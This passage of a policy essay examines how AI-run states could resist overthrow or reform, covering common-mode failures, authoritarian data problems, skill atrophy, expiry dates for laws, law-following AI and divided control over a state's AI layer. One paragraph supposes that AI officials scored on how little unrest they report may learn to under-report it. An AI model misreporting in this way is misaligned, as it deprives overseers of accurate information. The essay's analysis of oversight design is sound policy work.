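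Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables many components because they share a weakness. An airline with 10,000 spare computers would have gained nothing if all of them had installed the same update. The imagined state would face a similar danger if it ran taxes, police and fuel on copies of one AI model, which would be the cheapest option.

The AI layer repairs the damage when protesters block a depot, but if the AI layer itself fails, the state loses its means of repair and its police robots on the same day, and everybody can see it.

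In the earlier example, opponents who needed 100 days on average to organise had a 1% chance of finishing during a one-day repair. During a 30-day AI outage, they would have a 26% chance, or 45% if seeing motionless police robots persuaded people to join twice as fast. Even at 26%, one such outage every ten years would add 2.6 percentage points to the yearly risk of overthrow, which could cancel everything the state had gained from faster repairs.

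One could reply that a careful government would prepare for this. The Space Shuttle flew with four computers running identical software and a fifth running backup software written by a different company, in case a shared error disabled the four. Netflix deliberately shuts down some of its servers during working hours to make sure the rest can keep the service running. An AI-run state could keep several different models, put each in charge for a week every year, and send updates to one district first.

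Such measures would help, though probably less than one might hope. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers or teams independently wrote the same program. Across a million tests, the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated. AI models that learn from similar data may share mistakes in the same way. Rehearsals also cover only the problems somebody anticipated. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology points out that the harm some people suffered from AI companions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections has not happened.

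Backups also add expense and delay. Three different models cost more to build than one, and if all of them have to agree before the state acts, it has to wait for the slowest. Each also needs its own checks for loyalty and value drift. The backup least like the others would be a staff trained to run the fuel system with pen and paper, but the government would then depend again on people who might refuse, which it had automated partly to avoid.

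### What would the ruler know?

Around the start of 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about an illness like SARS. China had built a working online system for reporting such outbreaks, but the people who were supposed to use it had reasons not to. Until their political meetings were over, local officials kept announcing that there were no new cases.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that machine learning could deepen this old problem of dictatorship. Suppose police mostly arrest members of one minority, and an AI system uses the arrest records to predict who is dangerous. It sends more police to that minority, they make more arrests, and the new records seem to confirm its predictions. In a democracy, the people it wrongly targets can complain to courts and newspapers, but a dictator who has silenced them sees only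 results that match what he already believes.

Farrell later called these arguments "plausibility claims". *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes stronger evidence from the political scientist Eddie Yang, who used a Chinese company's model to score the political sensitivity of 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo. People who fear punishment avoid dangerous language, so an AI censor has few examples of it to learn from. Training the censor on more of these cautious posts barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, made it significantly more accurate. Yang writes in his abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), that more repression leaves less information in the data and so makes the AI perform worse.

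The improvement has limits, because people abroad talk about different things, and a Carnegie Endowment (2026) commentary notes that users keep inventing new puns and euphemisms to get past the censors. It also creates an odd problem for a world government. By eliminating every free country, such a government would remove its foreign enemies but also its best source of honest speech. (Yang tested how well AI recognises sensitive posts, though, and a secret plot may leave very different traces.)

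*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that better monitoring would not solve this. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for raising the alarm. With a low threshold, the state arrests innocent people and makes enemies, while with a high one it misses real opponents. The paper describes China as swinging between the two, most visibly when it abruptly dropped its COVID controls in late 2022.

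In their example, a system that is 99% accurate searches a million people for ten real threats and flags about 10,000 innocent people. They overstate the problem when they think no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, there would be about ten false alarms. Even with 10,000, an AGI could spend a full day examining each person before anyone made an arrest. At $10 an hour, this would cost $2.4 million in total. The harder problem is that people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for.

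Replacing human officials with loyal AI could remove one source of false information. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the COVID health codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest, so the codes no longer showed who was a health risk. AI officials with no careers to protect would have less reason to do this. But a ruler could recreate the problem by scoring AI systems in training on how little unrest they report, because they may then learn to report little unrest however much there is.

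A government can also stay in power while knowing very little about what its people think. A commenter on Farrell's post points out that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without especially good data on public opinion, helped by a loyal elite and a close bond with the army. Iran had installed AI cameras to enforce its dress code, but they did not prevent the huge protests of January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived through extreme violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people. It still depended on soldiers being willing to shoot, an uncertainty that robots would remove.

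Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI surveillance still works well for finding a known suspect, and PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* concludes that it has made organising anonymously much harder. The information problem therefore seems most dangerous for a government that needs public consent or human soldiers. A dominant institution with robots that obey it could misjudge public opinion for decades without falling, though it could still ruin the economy by acting on false reports about harvests or reactors.

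### How quickly do institutions adopt AI?

In 1899, seventeen years after Thomas Edison opened his first power stations, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Owners had to redesign whole buildings before the motors were much use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a similar delay with AI. In slides about their 2025 paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will come "over decades".

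A review in Jotwell explains Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning with the example of legal research. Developers have to create a better language model, someone has to turn it into a tool for lawyers, and law firms have to adopt that tool. Narayanan and Kapoor think most recent progress has been in the models, and that widespread adoption is still a long way off.

Adoption figures give them some support. In late 2025, only about 18% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. A firm can count as using AI if its staff draft emails with it, which is very different from letting AI rewrite the firm's rules.

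When an institution automates only part of a process, the remaining human steps can greatly limit the speed gain. Suppose that reopening a depot takes ten approvals of one day each, and AI cuts nine of them to a minute each. The whole process still takes just over a day because one official has to sign. That is about ten times faster than before, even though nine of the steps are 1,440 times faster. The institution gets the full benefit only when it automates the last human step, which is likely to be the one where somebody has a legal duty or a strong reason to keep control.

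*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that adoption is slow where mistakes are dangerous, but objects that they use such points to play down AI's impact. Company surveys are also a poor guide to what a frightened government would do. Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, without waiting to see whether it was profitable. And slow adoption would only delay lock-in. A state that took forty years to automate its police could still be very hard to overthrow afterwards, although its citizens would have had much longer to notice and object.

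### Losing the people who could take over

After four Polish clinics introduced AI to help find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies, their doctors seem to have become worse at finding them alone. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* found that, without AI, doctors detected adenomas in 28% of patients before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have contributed to the drop. *Robustness and complexity* (Frank, 2023) describes a related effect in biology. When an organism reliably corrects the errors of its parts, each part is under less pressure to work well and may become less reliable.

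Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, applies the idea to whole governments. "Policy myopia" is the habit of responding to visible crises while neglecting slower dangers. Sahoo argues that it pushes governments to hand decisions to fast AI systems, after which their staff lose the ability to question those decisions, and so hand over more. In the model, C is the human capacity to contest and change what the AI recommends, and D is the share of decisions that people leave to it:

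next year's C = this year's C × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

In Sahoo's simulation, a government loses 17% of its remaining human capacity each year if AI makes every decision and people stop practising. At that rate, half is gone in under four years, and less than 4% is left after 18. The simulation puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years, or anywhere from 8 to 50 with other loss rates. After that, rebuilding human expertise would supposedly cost more than any government would rationally spend.

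But the equation contains only losses, so hiring and training can't raise capacity. Sahoo tests three sets of loss rates and treats their shared outcome as a sign that the result is robust, but none of them could have produced a recovery. If training closed a tenth of the gap to full capacity each year, capacity would settle at about 37% rather than zero, even with the full 17% loss. That might be too little to govern well, but a government could raise it by training more people. Sahoo's own chart shows capacity recovering under a full package of reforms, a recovery the published equation can't produce.

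The historical evidence is also thin. Sahoo reports that inflation-adjusted US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. The paper gives the 2007 figure as about 86% of all federal spending, but the government spent around $2.7 trillion that year, so the percentage must refer to a much smaller total. A budget also doesn't measure what staff can do, and these cuts had little to do with AI. Sahoo acknowledges that one country's budget is not enough evidence and that the loss rates are very uncertain.

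Sahoo also concedes that smooth equations can't show an institution collapsing suddenly. This omission is serious because the loss of human skill makes it harder for people to take decisions back from a working AI layer, but also leaves nobody able to run the country if that layer breaks. For example, a state whose engineers had forgotten how to route fuel by hand would be hard to reform but very vulnerable to a software fault like CrowdStrike's.

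Even a collapse might change less than rebels hoped. Rebels who captured the ministries during an outage would have a hungry population and no officials who knew how to feed it. Their quickest way to restore food deliveries would be to restart the old AI system, along with the rules it had been enforcing.

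## Can a highly stable system be kept open to change?

How hard a state is to overthrow is a separate matter from how hard its rules are to change. Nobody has overthrown the British state by force since 1688, yet Parliament can change almost any law by a simple majority. In eighteenth-century Poland, a single member of parliament could block all of a session's laws, so reform was nearly impossible, but the country was weak, and by 1795 its neighbours had divided it up between them. Rebels who overthrew a state and restarted its old AI system to get food moving again would inherit the system's rules, and they might or might not be able to change them.

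The argument about speed applies only to overthrow. An AI layer that gets fuel past a blockade by evening could also transfer control of the police robots to a new government the morning after an election. The state would then be stable against everything except voting. Finnveden and colleagues think this could be good, but add that building such an institution might require some of the same methods as locking in particular values. To keep voters in charge, a state would have to protect its election rules from drift and attack, much as a dictator would protect his own wishes.

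### Who could close the route?

In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. Nazi paramilitaries filled the building and the police kept the Communist members away, but the vote formally met the constitution's requirements for an amendment. An institution that can be changed only by voting could end the same way if people are allowed to vote to abolish voting.

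More quietly, the engineers who maintain the AI layer could retrain it to favour the ruling party, or officials could strike opponents off the voting register. Elections would still take place but would no longer change anything.

Even a small risk of this adds up if nobody can reopen the route afterwards. Suppose elections come every four years and each government has a 2% chance of ending them for good. Free elections would then have about a 50% chance of surviving 136 years. To have the same chance of surviving a thousand years, the risk per government would have to be below 0.3%. West Germany regained free elections after the Nazis lost a war, and Spain did after Franco died, but a closed state with AGI might never be defeated in war or lose its ruler.

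One defence is to make some rules unchangeable. West Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, and police robots could support such a rule by refusing every order to cancel an election. But Britain repeatedly postponed its general election during the Second World War, until 1945, and few people now think the delay was wrong. Robots that allowed delays in an emergency would have to judge whether the emergency was real, and a government that wanted to stay in power would try to persuade them that it was.

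### Correcting mistakes without a revolution

Late on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Enough members got inside to vote 190 to 0 against him, and he backed down about six hours after his announcement. The Constitutional Court removed him the following April, and voters elected an opposition candidate in June. The country corrected a serious abuse of power without changing its system of government. Many of the soldiers were slow to use force, which helped. If Yoon had commanded robots that obeyed him, the members might never have reached the chamber.

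Amendable constitutions can help correct mistakes that unfold more slowly. The United States banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919 and repealed the ban with another in 1933. Federalism lets part of a country try a change first. Wyoming gave women the vote in 1869, half a century before the national constitution did, so the rest of the country could see what happened.

Schliesser complains that MacAskill neglects institutions like these and treats technology as what determines whether values become locked in. He wants more attention to the practices that prevent empires and keep cultures diverse. The South Korean case partly supports his view, since the army had the technology to keep parliament closed. But the institutions relied on human soldiers, and technology could still replace those soldiers.

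*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) examines how AGI could upset the balance between state and society. It uses the idea of a "narrow corridor" from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that free societies need a state strong enough to govern and a society strong enough to restrain it. AGI could give the state too much power over its citizens. If companies and individuals adopted AGI faster than the government did, it could also leave the state too weak to collect taxes or carry out the reforms people had voted for.

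Bullock and colleagues give enforcement as one example of how the state could become too strong. In 2022 American regulators had Tesla recall driving software because its cars rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do this, and the police mostly ignore it. If the state used AI to punish every breach of every law, rules that people tolerate only because nobody enforces them would become oppressive. Reform could also get harder. In many countries gay couples lived together illegally for decades, and their neighbours' experience of them helped to change the law. Bullock and colleagues think strict enforcement could help by exposing bad laws and pushing legislators to fix them, but this depends on legislators answering to the public.

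They also discuss "digital twins", AI systems that imitate a citizen's political views and could vote on the citizen's behalf. If a twin were right in 99% of cases, they think it would seem reasonable to use it when you lacked the time or knowledge to decide yourself. But errors matter more if they all go the same way. If one company built everybody's twin and 1% of all votes went to the wrong side, this could reverse any result closer than 51% to 49%. A twin could also keep voting for what its owner believed ten years ago, which would make it harder for a society to change its mind.

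They recommend technology that protects privacy, new ways for citizens to take part in decisions, and agencies that combine AI with human judgement. These measures would probably help a government that wanted to stay within the corridor, but would do much less to restrain one that didn't.

### Giving power an expiry date

Thomas Jefferson told James Madison in 1789 that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill makes a similar proposal in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). Since AGI could enforce a commitment indefinitely, he wants major new laws and institutions to lapse after a period such as 20 years unless they are renewed. He thinks expiry dates are most useful where people don't yet know the right answer, such as on the rights of AI systems or the ownership of space.

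An expiry date means that a law's supporters need a majority to renew it, instead of its opponents needing one to repeal it. In an evenly split legislature, a temporary law would therefore lapse where a permanent one would survive. Temporary terms can also make an agreement easier to reach. MacAskill's example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders began with interim agreements, which helped bring in countries besides the United States. They started negotiating permanent terms after five years, and those took effect four years later.

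But the Enabling Act was also due to expire, in 1937. A parliament under Nazi control renewed it that year and again in 1939, and Hitler extended it himself in 1943. Renewal can also become routine. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. Congress did, however, let a surveillance power in the Patriot Act lapse in 2020. An expiry date works best when whoever wants to keep the power doesn't control the renewal.

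Twenty years could also be far too long if AI makes society change much faster. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. Suppose the limit is what the world's computers would do in 20 years at today's rate, and their capacity doubles every year. The law would expire in just under four years. This would keep renewals in step with AI, but human legislators might not have time to think about each one.

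Some rules probably shouldn't expire. Madison replied to Jefferson that if a government had to be renewed so often, there might be a gap with no government in force. If the rule requiring elections lapsed during a crisis, whoever held power might decide what replaced it.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

A vote against renewal has no effect if police robots don't comply with it. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents, especially those in government, should serve their superiors but refuse to break the law for them. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". A human official who obeys an illegal order risks prison, but a henchman's only reason to follow the law would be to keep its superior out of trouble.

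One example from O'Keefe and colleagues is a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner could sue a human warden. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the AI isn't legally a person and the state may be immune. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the government to test agents before using them in sensitive jobs. The government could also run its agents only on chips that can't run uncertified ones.

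Designing AI to refuse orders that would help someone seize power illegally could restore some of the protection that a government loses when it automates its soldiers and officials, including protection against AI-enabled coups. If a president ordered robot soldiers to close parliament, they would refuse. This depends on AI refusing reliably, which developers can't yet ensure.

The agents would also need to know what the law requires. They could predict what a court would decide, but many questions about presidential power never reach a court. An American president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. If the agents accepted these interpretations, the president could declare his own order legal, but if they didn't, AI systems would be overruling an elected president. A single judge might also change how every agent in the country behaved, so O'Keefe and colleagues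 suggest sending such disputes to randomly chosen panels of judges.

*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate over whether AI agents should follow the wording of a law or its purpose. Human officials answer this differently from case to case, but a developer's choice would apply everywhere at once. Some workshop participants also worried that giving AI its own legal duties would draw attention away from the companies that build it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful when huge numbers of very fast agents do, so agents could obey every existing law and still cause damage.

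Law-following AI can protect the route to reform only where the law already protects it. Robots that followed the law would also follow an Enabling Act if a parliament passed one properly. In a dictatorship, they would enforce the dictator's laws more faithfully than human officers do.

### Dividing control and keeping human staff

A ruler might also try to replace law-following agents with henchmen. To make this harder, MacAskill suggests buying military AI from several companies and having more than one branch of government oversee it.

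Suppose three bodies each hold a key to the police AI. In any decade, each has a 5% chance of falling under the ruler's control. When an urgent change is needed, each also has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing it. If these chances are independent, the number of keys required to change the AI greatly affects both the risk that the ruler can change it alone and the risk that an urgent change is blocked.

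| Keys needed to change the AI | Chance per decade that the ruler gets control | Chance that an urgent change fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one of three | 14% | 1 in 8,000 |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 1 in 8,000 | 14% |

Requiring two keys seems a good compromise if each body's chance of being captured is independent of the others', but a ruler who appointed the heads of all three could capture them together.

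Countries could divide control too. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply essential parts of the process of making advanced chips. MacAskill thinks this would give them substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, and that they could gain more by building data centres and better factories of their own. But refusing to supply chips would work slowly, because the installed ones would keep running. A government that lost a tenth of its chips each year and couldn't replace them would still have 59% after five years. It might also respond by building its own factories or invading a supplier.

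Control of the AI layer matters less if nobody can live without it. Voters might choose to shut it down, then have to restore it three days later because petrol stations had run out of fuel. A state could keep enough trained people to run fuel supply, power and payments without AI, and switch off the AI in one district each month so they could practise. The US Naval Academy similarly resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015 in case satellite navigation failed.

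These workers could also refuse orders, so a would-be dictator would want to dismiss them. An honest finance minister might do so first to save money. After twenty years without a serious failure, a government would struggle to justify paying thousands of people to practise jobs that AI did better.

### The lock-in paradox

Most of these safeguards require people to fix something in place, such as an election rule or the way the keys are shared out. MacAskill describes a general version of this problem, the "lock-in paradox", in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a much more complete lock-in of values. Without limits on competition, the ideologies that produced the most military power would eventually suppress the others. He suggests protecting certain forms of free speech and stopping any one country from becoming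 too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market. This would give humanity time for a "long reflection", when people in a safe world might debate values for centuries before doing anything irreversible.

In reply to this proposal, Hanson worries that a world authority could lock in its own values, and he complains in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that MacAskill doesn't consider this danger. He accepts that competition may make values converge in the long run, but guesses that they would converge much faster under a central regulator. He also suspects that many people who favour regulation think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose in competition.

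The objection is strongest when the guardian needs overwhelming force. An authority that could keep any country from growing too large would need the power to coerce the largest countries. A court with no army is much less dangerous, and so are robots that refuse illegal orders, because refusing doesn't let anybody conquer a country. But refusal alone can't stop a foreign army, so an open society would still need forces that can fight, and somebody would have to control them.

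In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill recognises a similar danger. He suggests slowing the intelligence explosion by giving one country or project a large enough lead to pause without being overtaken, but warns that this could create a single extremely powerful entity. He prefers versions in which several companies or democratic countries share power, or the whole world takes part. He would also consider making the project's governance explicitly temporary. That doesn't fully answer Hanson, since a powerful enough project could ignore the time limit.

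### What can anyone halt today?

The European Union has the clearest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It acts through its AI Office, whose evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

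So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information in August, one about safety and security and another sent to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, but neither a request nor an evaluation takes a model off the market. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that the requests don't mean a company has broken the law. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

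Legislators have already revised the law behind these powers. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amendment in July postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, while adding new bans and stronger enforcement tools. One ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The law is open to change, which also means companies and governments can lobby to weaken it.

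In the United States, the companies hold most of the power to stop AI development. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face criticism but no legal penalty.

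Companies have also paused their own work. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026), and later halted training of its most capable models for 11 days. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Executives can order such pauses quickly because they don't need permission from a court or regulator, but they can also end them without it.

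All of these powers apply to companies that develop or sell AI. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Commission could make a company withdraw a chatbot but couldn't order a government to switch off its army's robots.
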